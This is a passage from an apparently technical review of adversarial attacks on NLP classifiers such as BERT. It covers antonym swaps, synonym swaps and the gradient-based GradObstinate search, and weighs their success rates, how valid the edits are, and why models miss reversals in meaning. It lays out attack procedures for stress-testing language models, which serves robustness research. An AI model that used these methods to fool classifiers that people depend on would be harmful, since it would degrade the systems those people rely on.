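Researchers have checked synonym swaps more closely, and the results give reason for caution about any attack that relies on word lists. Jin and colleagues, who built TextFooler, found that people usually gave the original and attacked texts the same label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used a stricter test. Raters saw both versions and scored, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The threshold for an acceptable edit was 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's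 edits averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

They also found, using the automatic grammar checker LanguageTool rather than human raters, that 38% of the edits introduced grammatical errors. The rate was 50% for TextFooler and 32% for the genetic attack.

Some of the edits plainly changed the correct label. TextFooler turned a positive review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its prediction to negative, which counted as an error. Swaps like this inflate the success rate of synonym attacks, because the classifier was right to change its prediction. Invalid swaps also inflate the success rate of antonym attacks, when an antonym leaves the correct label unchanged and the classifier rightly keeps its prediction.

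Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler by requiring much closer synonyms and more similar sentences, and by rejecting any edit that added a grammatical error. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4 on the three review datasets that people rated. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The stricter rules probably also rejected some valid edits, so the fall overstates how many of the original successes were invalid. Nobody has published a comparable before-and-after test for the antonym attack of Chen and colleagues.

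Morris and colleagues warn against checking an edit by asking people whether two texts are "similar", because readers may say yes to texts that differ by only a few words but have different meanings. This mistake is especially likely with an antonym swap, which changes just one word. Showing people only the edited pair and asking for its label would be safer.

### Edits that people write or verify

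The alternative to checking automatic swaps is to have people write the edits, as *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) does with contrast sets. A contrast set is any sample of pairs (*x′*, *y′*) in which *x′* is close to an original input *x*, with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε* for some distance *d* and limit *ε*, and *y′* is the correct label for *x′*. The set may contain edits that change the label and edits that don't, so it can expose both obstinate and fickle behaviour.

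Gardner and colleagues score a model by its contrast consistency, the share of sets in which it labels every member correctly. A model that had an independent 0.8 chance of labeling each input correctly would be consistent on 64% of sets with two members but only 41% of sets with four, so scores are comparable only between sets of similar size.

For most of the datasets in the project, an NLP researcher needed one to three minutes per edited example, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. An antonym attack can produce 1,000 examples in minutes.

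Kaushik and colleagues, in *Learning The Difference That Makes A Difference With Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers rather than experts to revise texts. Each worker received a text and a new target label, and had to make the new label correct while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. For NLI, workers made one edit to the premise alone and one to the hypothesis alone for each of the two other labels, so each original pair could yield four edited pairs. About 1,670 training pairs yielded 6,600 edited pairs.

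These edits also give independent evidence of the weakness, with labels that don't depend on a dictionary. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on 500,000 ordinary NLI pairs. It was right on 90.4% of the original test pairs and 64.3% of the edited ones. Some of the extra errors may not be obstinate, since with three possible labels the classifier could have switched to another wrong label. Workers could also rewrite more than one word. So the drop shows that classifiers often mishandle edits that change the label, but we can't use it to fill in the missing value of *m* for antonym swaps.

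A cheaper compromise is to let a program make the edits and ask people only to check them. Glockner and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, showed each automatically built pair to three crowd workers, who answered three yes-or-no questions:

1. Do the two sentences describe the same event?
2. Does the hypothesis add new information to the premise?
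3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical?

Glockner and colleagues discarded a pair if any worker answered yes to the third question. Otherwise, a "no" to the first question meant contradiction. If the sentences described the same event, new information meant neutral, and no new information meant entailment. The majority label became the gold label.

The workers' Fleiss' kappa was 0.61, which Glockner and colleagues describe as substantial agreement (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They had told the workers to assume that both sentences described the same event, following the practice of SNLI. This affects converses such as "buys" and "sells". "A man buys a car" and "A man sells a car" can both be true, but a worker who has to picture a single event will probably call them a contradiction. Anyone who checks antonym swaps needs to use the same convention as the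 dataset that supplied the original sentences.

### Language models as judges

Since human labels are expensive, researchers increasingly ask language models whether an edit has changed the label. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested how well this works. They used five language models to write edits intended to change the gold label, then had 90 native English speakers label a sample. At least two people labeled each sampled edit, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.55.

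According to human labels, every sampled edit on SNLI changed the correct label, but only 42% to 73% did on film reviews, depending on the model and the prompting method. These edits were free rewrites rather than antonym swaps, so the figures are not estimates of *v*. They do show that edits meant to change the label do not always do so, and that their success rate can vary greatly between tasks.

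Wang and colleagues compared the human results with those of 15 judge models. Even the best judge differed from people by almost 23 percentage points on average. On SNLI, where people found that every edit had changed the label, the judges' figures were 14 to 62 points lower. On film reviews, the judges' figures were usually higher than people's.

Classifiers fine-tuned on the dataset in question, including BERT and RoBERTa, were often among the worst at detecting label changes, although they were generally the most accurate on ordinary test data. Using such a classifier to check antonym swaps would also be circular, because the attack is meant to measure the failure to detect label changes.

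Newer results are better than those from 2025. Klein asked two language models whether a restaurant review gave the same opinion of the food, and of the service, before and after people edited it. Five workers had already labelled each version. The stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the human majority 92% of the time, about as often as a single worker agreed with the other four (90% to 91%). The weaker model, Qwen3-32B, agreed 77% to 84% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from the question, since comparing two versions of a text could be easier than labelling one from scratch.

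The two judges often disagreed about which edits to accept, mostly because the Qwen judge was much stricter. The kappa between their decisions ranged from 0.06 to 0.55 across Klein's datasets. Klein therefore kept an edit only if both judges accepted it. On the restaurant reviews, this rule rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the correct ones. By the human labels, 94% of the edits it kept were correct, compared with 83% before filtering. A filter like this could produce a cleaner set of antonym examples, but its acceptance rate would be a poor estimate of *v* because the filter would reject many valid swaps.

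## Which tasks the attack suits

An antonym attack works best when the correct label describes a relation between two texts. The attacker replaces a word in one text with its antonym and leaves the other text unchanged. If the two texts agreed before the swap, they probably disagree after it. Chen and colleagues chose NLI and paraphrase identification for this reason, and they list the restriction to sentence pairs as a limitation of their method.

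When a task classifies a single text, there is no second text to compare the swapped word against. The label depends on what the text expresses, such as an opinion or a topic, and many of its words don't affect that. Even when a task classifies pairs of texts, the effect of an antonym swap varies by class.

### Natural language inference

The attack suits entailment best, because replacing almost any content word in the hypothesis with its antonym produces a claim that the premise doesn't support. For example, "A young man is asleep on a bench" entails "A man is asleep" but contradicts "A man is awake".

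Editing the premise is less reliable than editing the hypothesis because premises usually contain details that the hypothesis leaves out. For example, if the premise describes a young man asleep on a bench and the hypothesis is "a man is asleep", changing "young" to "old" in the premise doesn't change the correct label. Chen and colleagues let the attacker edit either sentence. An attacker who edited only hypotheses would avoid this problem but would miss some valid swaps.

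Contradictions more often keep their label after a swap. This is partly because antonyms like "hot" and "cold" are gradable, and partly because two sentences may clash at only one word, in which case the attacker has to swap that word to change the label. For example, "A tall man is running" and "A short man is running" both contradict the premise about the sleeping man. Chen and colleagues give one success rate for entailments and contradictions together, so we can't tell how many of the successes are contradictions whose label didn't change.

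They leave out neutral pairs because an antonym swap usually doesn't change the label. If a premise doesn't settle whether a man is rich, it normally doesn't settle whether he is poor either. Some swaps do change the label. "The soup is not cold" leaves open whether the soup is hot, but it contradicts "The soup is cold", so replacing "hot" with "cold" would turn a neutral pair into a contradiction. Excluding all neutral pairs loses a few valid examples like this one, but including them would add many more invalid ones.

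The third label also means that the success rate leaves out some errors. Suppose a swap turns an entailment into a contradiction and the classifier changes its prediction to "neutral". The attack counts as a failure because the prediction changed, but the classifier is still wrong.

### Paraphrase identification

Here the attack is limited to duplicate questions. A one-word swap rarely turns two different questions into duplicates, because it would have to remove the only difference between them. For example, "How do I gain weight fast?" and "How do I lose weight fast?" become identical if "gain" changes to "lose", but most non-duplicates differ in more than one word or in a word with no antonym.

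### Success rates with ordinary training

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets for each task. For NLI, they used MultiNLI, whose premises come from many kinds of speech and writing, and SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs about everyday scenes. For paraphrase identification, they used Quora Question Pairs and the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC). MRPC consists of sentence pairs from online news, which people have judged to be equivalent or not. The results for BERT with ordinary training were:

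| Dataset | Task | Accuracy | Antonym attack success | Synonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | NLI | 84.0% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| SNLI | NLI | 90.8% | 69.9% | 27.5% |
| Quora Question Pairs | Paraphrase identification | 90.8% | 44.9% | 21.2% |
| MRPC | Paraphrase identification | 85.4% | 67.8% | 8.2% |

RoBERTa did slightly better, with antonym success rates of 55.9% on MultiNLI and 40.5% on the Quora questions.

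Accuracy is a poor predictor of how often the attack succeeds. BERT was equally accurate on SNLI and on the Quora questions, yet the antonym attack succeeded 25 percentage points more often on SNLI. Unfamiliar text also seems to make little difference. On MultiNLI's second validation set, which contains kinds of text absent from the training data, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time, almost the same rate as on familiar text.

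The oddest row is MRPC, where the synonym attack changed BERT's prediction on only 8% of inputs, even with no limit on how many words it could replace. BERT's predictions on this dataset seem hard to change by any kind of word replacement, which would make the classifier look robust in a synonym test and weak in an antonym test. A researcher who ran only the synonym attack would rank MRPC as the safest of the four datasets.

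### Reading comprehension

A reading comprehension model also works with two texts, a question and a paragraph, and the label is the answer. The best-known dataset, SQuAD, has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. In the first version, every question had an answer, so a model trained on it had no way to respond correctly when an antonym swap left a question without one.

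*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. A model has to abstain when the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. Crowd workers wrote the new questions, which had to be about things mentioned in the paragraph. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer.

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 20 used an antonym and another 9 added or removed a negation. One question, "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?", accompanies a paragraph about how the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the tropical rainforest to spread. A model that answers "the dinosaurs" has missed the reversal. These questions aren't obstinate examples in the strict sense, because the workers wrote new questions instead of editing ones that a particular model had answered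 correctly.

The questions people wrote for SQuAD 2.0 were also harder than mechanical swaps. Rajpurkar and colleagues made a second set of unanswerable questions using the question-altering rules of Jia and Liang, which include WordNet antonym swaps. The best model of the time scored 89.6 F1 when trained and tested with the rule-based questions, but only 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0. A model that handles automatic antonym swaps may still fail on the reversals that people write.

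#### How often the swap removes the answer

In *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023) automated the antonym swap for SQuAD and asked people to check the results. Their program replaces one noun, verb or adjective with a WordNet antonym. If several versions are possible, it keeps the one that the language model GPT-2 scores as most natural. For "When did Beyonce start becoming popular?", it chooses "When did Beyonce start becoming unpopular?" over the clumsier "When did Beyonce end becoming popular?"

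The program also skips questions that would probably still have an answer after the swap, such as "How big are ostrich eggs?", yes-or-no questions, and questions that offer a choice between two options. Chen and colleagues describe no such rules for their attack on the Quora questions, where the same problem can occur.

Three people judged 100 of the resulting questions, some made by antonym swaps and others by swapping one name for another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the questions averaged 0.78 for being unanswerable, close to the 0.83 for questions written by crowd workers. Gautam and colleagues estimated that around 20% of the questions were faulty. Some faults were hard to foresee. "Chopin's father married who?" became "Chopin's mother married who?", which the paragraph also answers because it names both partners. "What beverage is consumed by more people in Kathmandu, coffee or tea?" became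 a question about "less people", and a paragraph that compares the two drinks answers both versions.

The 0.78 figure is the closest we have to a human-checked value of *v*, the share of swaps that change the gold label. It doesn't apply directly to NLI or paraphrase identification, because it mixes two kinds of swap and comes from a different task. The program's filters also removed some of the swaps most likely to fail, so *v* would probably be lower for an unfiltered attack.

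#### Swapping in words other than antonyms

Welbl and colleagues attacked reading comprehension without using antonyms. One version of their attack replaced words with others of the same part of speech, drawn at random from a large pool. "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" might become "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" The other version replaced names with names of the same type, such as "Italy" with "Las Vegas". The search could make several replacements in a row. BERT gave "San Mateo" a 98% probability as the answer to "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline", the probability rose to 99%.

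Welbl and colleagues then inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind:

| Result of the swap | Part-of-speech swaps | Name swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: the question needs a different answer or has none | 51% | 84% |
| Same answer as before | 15% | 5% |
| Incoherent meaning | 24% | 5% |
| Grammatical error | 10% | 6% |

With a large search, the part-of-speech attack succeeded on 95% of questions and the name attack on about 55%. Multiplying each rate by the share of that attack's examples that were valid gives roughly 48% and 46%, so nearly all of the difference comes from invalid examples. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because a question with one invalid example may also have a valid one.

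A quarter of the part-of-speech swaps made no sense, as in "Who built the monks?" Antonym swaps should produce nonsense less often, since a word and its opposite usually apply to the same things. A person can install or uninstall a program, and can patronize or boycott monks.

The name attack also shows why the model must be able to abstain. With a small search, it succeeded on 70% of questions against BERT trained on the first version of SQuAD, but on 34% against BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0. Welbl and colleagues consider the 70% figure hard to interpret because nobody had defined what the model should do with an unanswerable question.

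Even when a model correctly abstains, it may be relying on a superficial cue. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested models from five datasets on negated questions. Most kept giving the original answer. The exception was the SQuAD 2.0 model, whose score against the original answers fell from 75.6 to 2.0, as it should have. However, 85% of its training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, so the model could have learned to abstain whenever a question contained one of these words. An antonym provides no such cue, so it better tests whether a model detects the reversal in meaning.

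Models other than BERT share this weakness. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2021) reports that 12 model configurations, tested on four training datasets, consistently had trouble with edits that changed the meaning of the text.

### Tasks with a single text

The attack can fail on sentiment analysis because the word it reverses is often the one the classifier relies on. If a film review is positive because it contains the word "good", replacing that word with "bad" can reverse the opinion, but a classifier has probably learned to rely on the same word and will correctly change its prediction.

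Swapping words that don't express the opinion causes the opposite problem, because the correct label stays the same along with the prediction. An obstinate example needs a word that matters to the reader but whose usual tone misleads the classifier. For example, changing "dull" to "lively" in "The film is never dull" turns praise into a complaint. A classifier that mainly adds up the tone of individual words could count "lively" as positive and keep predicting "positive".

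Topic classification is a poor choice because swapping in an antonym rarely changes the topic, as in the pizza example from Harel-Canada and colleagues. Even a perfect topic classifier would keep its prediction after nearly every swap, so the attack's measured success rate would be close to 100%.

Chen and colleagues also tried toxicity detection, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They added or removed toxic words instead of swapping antonyms, because insults rarely have useful ones. Adding toxic words succeeded almost 100% of the time. They dropped the task because they wanted to test whether training against synonym swaps makes obstinate errors more common, and a rate already near 100% could hardly rise.

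The paper doesn't explain why the rate was so high. Perhaps the attacker could choose among many toxic words and needed only one that the classifier overlooked. Some of the successes may also be invalid, because a comment can contain an insult without being toxic, for example when someone reports what another user called them.

### GradObstinate: searching the whole vocabulary

A dictionary limits the attacker to words that have antonyms. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (Wang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) introduces GradObstinate, a method that removes this limit and can replace a word with anything in the classifier's vocabulary. The attacker needs access to the classifier's internals, because the search uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input.

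The attacker first chooses the word to replace, using a technique called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank input *b*, in which placeholders stand in for the words, and moves gradually towards the real input *x*. Along the way, it adds up how strongly the classifier's output *f* responds to each part of the input:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*

The word with the highest total is the target. The search for a substitute then runs as follows:

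1. Represent the target word as a list of numbers with one entry for each item in the vocabulary. The entry for the word itself is 1 and all the others are 0.
2. Add random noise *z* to the list, keeping each noise value between −1 and 1.
3. Run the classifier on the altered input and compute the loss *L*, which measures how far its output is from the original output.
4. Adjust the noise to reduce the loss: *z* ← *z* − *η* · sign(∂*L*/∂*z*), where *η* is the step size.
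5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the prediction matches the original one, or for at most 1,000 steps.
6. Take the vocabulary item with the largest entry as the new word.
7. Reject the result if WordNet lists the new word as a synonym of the old one, or if GPT-2 answers yes when asked whether the two sentences are semantically similar.

The attacker repeats the search from ten random starting points and counts a success if at least one of them works. Wang, Shi and Zhang compared this with antonym swaps on several tasks, with a different classifier for each. SST-2 is a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The figures are for the test data, or for the validation data in the case of SQuAD:

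| Dataset | Classifier | GradObstinate | Antonym swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Electra | 97.5% | 50.1% |
| MRPC | ALBERT | 95.8% | 0.6% |
| SNLI | DistilBERT | 95.1% | 24.1% |
| SQuAD | RoBERTa | 89.3% | 5.2% |

The GradObstinate figures for SST-2 and MRPC are switched in an appendix, but they are so close that this makes little difference.

The comparison heavily favours GradObstinate, because it has ten attempts and tens of thousands of possible substitutes, while a word has at most a few antonyms.

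How much the gradients contribute is also unclear, because Wang, Shi and Zhang don't compare the method with random words. Some of their other results suggest that almost any word might work. They took substitutes that the search had found for some sentences and inserted them into others. Replacing "people" with "async" left DistilBERT's prediction unchanged in 45,946 of 47,947 SNLI examples, or 96%. Replacing "yoga" with "burg" did so in 162 of 231, or 70%.

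### Whether "burg" changes the label

In Wang, Shi and Zhang's main example, "The women are doing yoga" becomes "The women are doing burg". The classifier's prediction doesn't change, and the sentence clearly no longer means what it did. But an obstinate example needs a new gold label, and it's hard to name one for a sentence that makes no sense. Tramèr and colleagues require an edited input to still have some label, which would probably exclude the "burg" sentence.

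Part of the problem is the definition. Chen and colleagues define the oracle *O* as returning an input's label, whereas Wang, Shi and Zhang define it as returning the input's meaning, so for them an edit qualifies if it changes the meaning. They acknowledge that changing the meaning may not change the label, and they introduce the WordNet and GPT-2 filters to deal with this. But both filters test whether the new sentence is similar to the old one, and neither tests the label. GPT-2 is also a weak judge, since OpenAI released it in 2019 and did not train it to follow instructions.

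Several of their published examples seem to keep the old label:

- A film review calls *Gangs of New York* "an unapologetic mess" whose only saving grace is how it ends. Replacing "mess" with "dixon" leaves the rest of the criticism in place, so the review is still negative.
- The hypothesis "An Asian man is surfing" contradicts a premise about a man aiming a gun at high altitude. Replacing "Asian" with "pi" doesn't affect the contradiction, because the man still isn't surfing.
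- In a non-equivalent MRPC pair, "pass" becomes "afghanistan" in a sentence about the US Senate. A garbled sentence is no more equivalent to its partner than the original was.

In each case, the classifier was right to keep its prediction. Other examples are better, such as replacing "remarkable" with "improper" in a favourable review. That swap does seem to remove the praise, but Electra still predicted "positive".

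Some substitutes aren't words. The most frequent ones for SNLI include fragments such as "unsett" and the start-of-text marker that some models use. Replacing a word with this marker is closer to deleting the word than to changing what the sentence claims.

Wang, Shi and Zhang also replaced up to ten words at once, enough to completely rewrite more than three quarters of the SNLI hypotheses. DistilBERT kept its prediction on 59% of the test examples. The researchers argue that this is a clear failure because the classifier could have answered "neutral" when the hypothesis had nothing to do with the premise. That is reasonable for entailments and contradictions, but about a third of SNLI pairs were already neutral, and for those "neutral" is still the right answer. If DistilBERT kept its prediction on all the neutral pairs, they would account for 33 of the 59 percentage points. The other 26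 would come from the remaining two thirds of the data, which would mean a failure rate of about 39% on those pairs.

GradObstinate is good evidence that classifiers can ignore nonsense in an important position, but weaker evidence about whether they notice a reversal in meaning. Replacing "asleep" with "awake" gives the sentence a definite new label, so a classifier that keeps its old answer is wrong.

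### Why antonyms scored 0.6% in one paper and 67.8% in another

Antonym swaps on MRPC succeeded 67.8% of the time for Chen and colleagues and 0.6% of the time for Wang, Shi and Zhang. The two papers describe different set-ups:

| | Chen and colleagues | Wang, Shi and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | BERT | ALBERT |
| Inputs counted | Pairs that the classifier labels correctly; for Quora, only duplicates | All inputs |
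| Sentence edited | Either | First only |
| Word attacked | Candidates ranked by the effect of deleting them | The one word with the highest integrated gradient |
| Pairs with no available antonym | Not stated | Failures, if the published formula also applies to antonyms |

Neither paper explains the gap, so what follows is inference.

The choice of inputs can't explain much of it. Chen and colleagues presumably attacked only equivalent pairs in MRPC, as they did with duplicates in the Quora data. Even if equivalent pairs made up only half of MRPC and the attack failed on all the other pairs, the rate over all inputs would still be about 34%.

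The difference between BERT and ALBERT is an unlikely explanation too. Other results from Wang, Shi and Zhang suggest that the 0.6% rate doesn't come from ALBERT reacting to almost every antonym. They tried about 60 fixed word substitutions on MRPC, and ALBERT's prediction never changed. This included 492 cases where "settlements" replaced "not" and 372 where "promised" replaced "have". A classifier that doesn't react to losing "not" would probably also keep its prediction after most antonym swaps, so the attack would succeed nearly every time it found an antonym.

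An antonym swap is impossible if the target word has no antonym. Wang, Shi and Zhang attack one word per input, and on MRPC the most frequent targets include "said", "for", "that", "he" and "percent". WordNet leaves out function words such as "for" and "that", and the others have no obvious opposite. Across their three sentence-pair datasets, most of the targets were punctuation marks, pronouns, adverbs or determiners.

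The other datasets fit this explanation. On SNLI, where antonyms succeeded 24% of the time, the frequent targets include "man", "woman" and "boy", which have antonyms. On SQuAD, where the rate was 5%, they include "the", "What" and "did". SST-2 had the highest rate, at 50%, possibly because the most important word in a film review is often an adjective such as "remarkable".

Results from Gautam and colleagues suggest how much the restriction to one word matters. Their program could change any noun, verb or adjective in a SQuAD question, and even after filtering it produced 34,180 antonym versions from 86,821 answerable questions, or 39%. The 67.8% reported by Chen and colleagues implies that most of the pairs they counted had a usable antonym. Either their attack moved down the ranking until it found one, or they left out the pairs that had none.

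The GPT-2 filter could also have lowered the 0.6%. Wang, Shi and Zhang don't say whether antonym swaps had to pass it. If they did, GPT-2 may have rejected some valid swaps because the two sentences looked alike.

The 0.6% is therefore best read as a measure of how rarely the highest-scoring word in a news sentence has an antonym. It doesn't show that antonym attacks are weak on MRPC or that ALBERT understands antonyms. Anyone planning an attack would do better to choose the target from the words that have antonyms, and to report how many inputs contain one.

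For each task, the table below lists the classes worth attacking and the most likely reason a swap would leave the correct label unchanged.

| Task | Classes to attack | Main risk of an unchanged label |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | Entailment; contradiction with more care; not neutral | The sentences still clash at another word, or the swap affects a detail of the premise that the hypothesis doesn't mention |
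| Paraphrase identification | Duplicate or equivalent pairs only | The opposite wording asks for the same information, as with "how big" and "how small" |
| Reading comprehension | Answerable questions, with a model that can abstain | The paragraph also answers the reversed question, with the same answer |
| Sentiment analysis | Positive and negative | Other words in the text still express the original opinion |
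| Topic classification | None | The text is still about the same subject |
| Toxicity detection | Non-toxic comments, by adding toxic words instead of antonyms | The comment only quotes or reports the added word |

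## Why classifiers keep their prediction

Researchers have three main explanations for why a classifier misses an antonym. Opposites have similar word vectors, classifiers judge sentence pairs partly by how many words they share, and training data contain few examples in which a single word decides the label. All three could be true at once, and some experiments support more than one. The training data explanation has the strongest evidence, because accuracy rises steeply once a classifier has seen the two words contrasted.

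### Antonyms have similar word vectors

Most methods compute a word vector, which is an embedding of a single word, from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Antonyms have very similar contexts. For example, soup can be too hot or too cold to eat. BERT learns in a related way, by predicting missing words, and either "hot" or "cold" would fit in "The soup is too ___ to eat."

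*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows that words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. The paper measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The five nearest neighbours of "east" include "west", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive" as well as "pricey" and "costly". Whole sentences with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors. PayPal's questions about revenue growth and revenue decline often had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

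Niu and Bansal found an even higher similarity in their dialogue experiment. They averaged the word vectors of each conversation before and after the antonym swaps and compared the averages. The similarity was 0.98 for both of their Ubuntu models, which they take to mean that the conversation had hardly changed for the model. Rewriting the messages with a neural paraphraser, which should keep the meaning, gave similarities of only 0.70 and 0.76.

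The similarity of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average over many words barely changes when one word is replaced. Suppose a conversation has 50 words whose vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other. Replacing one word with an unrelated one would leave a similarity of 49/50, which is also 0.98. The measure also ignores word order, so swapping neighbouring words gave a similarity of 1.00. The models' replies did change after the antonym swaps, even though their F1 scores did not.

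### Counter-fitting

Counter-fitting is the method that Mrkšić and colleagues developed to push antonyms apart. It adjusts finished word vectors using lists of synonyms and antonyms, without going back to the original text. Let *d*(*u*, *w*) = 1 − cos(*u*, *w*) be the distance between two vectors, and let *u′* and *w′* be the same vectors after adjustment. The procedure minimises the sum of three penalties:

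- Each pair of antonyms adds max(0, 1 − *d*(*u′*, *w′*)), which falls to zero once the vectors are at right angles.
- Each pair of synonyms adds *d*(*u′*, *w′*), which is zero only when the vectors point in the same direction.
- Each pair of words that started out close together adds max(0, *d*(*u′*, *w′*) − *d*(*u*, *w*)), so that old neighbours don't drift apart without a reason.

With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, this took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "east" no longer included "west", and those of "expensive" no longer included "cheaper" or "inexpensive".

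Mrkšić and colleagues then compared the vectors with SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. The correlation between GloVe's similarities and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Antonyms from WordNet raised it to 0.52 on their own, while synonyms alone raised it to 0.46. This suggests that a large part of the original vectors' error came from treating opposites as similar.

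Better vectors made less difference in one application. Mrkšić and colleagues used them to find rephrasings for a system that tracks what users want from a restaurant search, where mistaking "cheap" for "expensive" would be a serious error. Counter-fitting the vectors raised the system's score from 72.5 to 73.4.

A model can still encode the difference between two words when their vectors are similar. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to decide whether two words were synonyms, antonyms, unrelated, or a general term and a more specific one (in either order). At the best layer, the probe recognised 73% of antonym pairs from the activations of GPT-2, which is about BERT's size, and 98% from those of the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Antonyms were the easiest relation to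 recognise in all three models tested, and synonyms were the hardest.

Two vectors can therefore be close overall and still differ in a way that a classifier could learn to use. A probe can't show that the model uses this difference when it makes a prediction, and Diera and Scherp limit their claims accordingly. They presented the word pairs in short, neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together", which contain little else for the model to process. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that a classifier misses antonyms because their vectors are indistinguishable.

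### Classifiers rely on shared words

The two questions about analog and digital systems have eight words each and share seven of them. After "sameness" replaces "difference" in one question, they still share six. A classifier that treats shared words as a sign of a duplicate would barely change its output.

Sentence embeddings show a similar problem. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of sentences before and after an antonym swap, using both older models and large language models. The embeddings changed less than they had expected in every model, and they suggest that the many shared words masked the one that differed. The change could also have been small because the swapped words have similar vectors, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

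Training on the Quora data encourages classifiers to rely on word overlap. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes PAWS, another paraphrase dataset, whose designers deliberately changed the link between shared words and labels in the Quora questions.

#### HANS

The best-known test of this shortcut in NLI is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The dataset targets three versions of the shortcut:

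- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

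McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each version, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "non-entailment", so random guessing would score 50%. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, was right on 84% of ordinary test pairs. On HANS it scored:

| Version of the shortcut | Correct label is entailment | Correct label is non-entailment |
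|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

On HANS, BERT predicted entailment almost every time. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT got every pair wrong. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on both labels.

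Newly trained BERT models still do badly on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report average scores of 52.4% for BERT and 74.5% for RoBERTa. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT for more than 10 epochs, instead of the usual 3, significantly improves its score.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested whether overlap causes the predictions. A language model rewrote MultiNLI pairs to remove the overlap while keeping the logical relation, and a second model checked the result. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept their correct label. Removing the overlap lowered the probability that both BERT and RoBERTa assigned to entailment. The rewrites often removed several surface patterns at once, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

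#### What overlap doesn't explain

Overlap is probably not the main reason that antonym attacks succeed. If it were, RoBERTa, which scores higher on HANS, should resist them much better than BERT does. Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded on MultiNLI almost as often against RoBERTa (55.9%) as against BERT (57.5%). HANS mostly tests grammar and word order, and RoBERTa may have improved on those without improving on opposites.

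Overlap is also a poor explanation for why classifiers keep predicting "contradiction" on some of the attacked NLI pairs, because the shortcut favours entailment. It also doesn't explain why the probability of "duplicate" rose in the Quora example, even though the questions had one fewer word in common.

A test with meaningless additions only partly supports the overlap explanation. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) added "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis, which reduces its overlap with the premise without affecting the label. BERT's accuracy fell from 86% to 61%, mostly because it labelled entailment pairs as neutral, as the overlap explanation predicts. But RoBERTa mostly made the opposite mistake, labelling neutral pairs as entailment. And XLNet's accuracy recovered almost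 completely when they added the phrase several times, although this reduced the overlap further.

### Training rarely penalises ignoring one word

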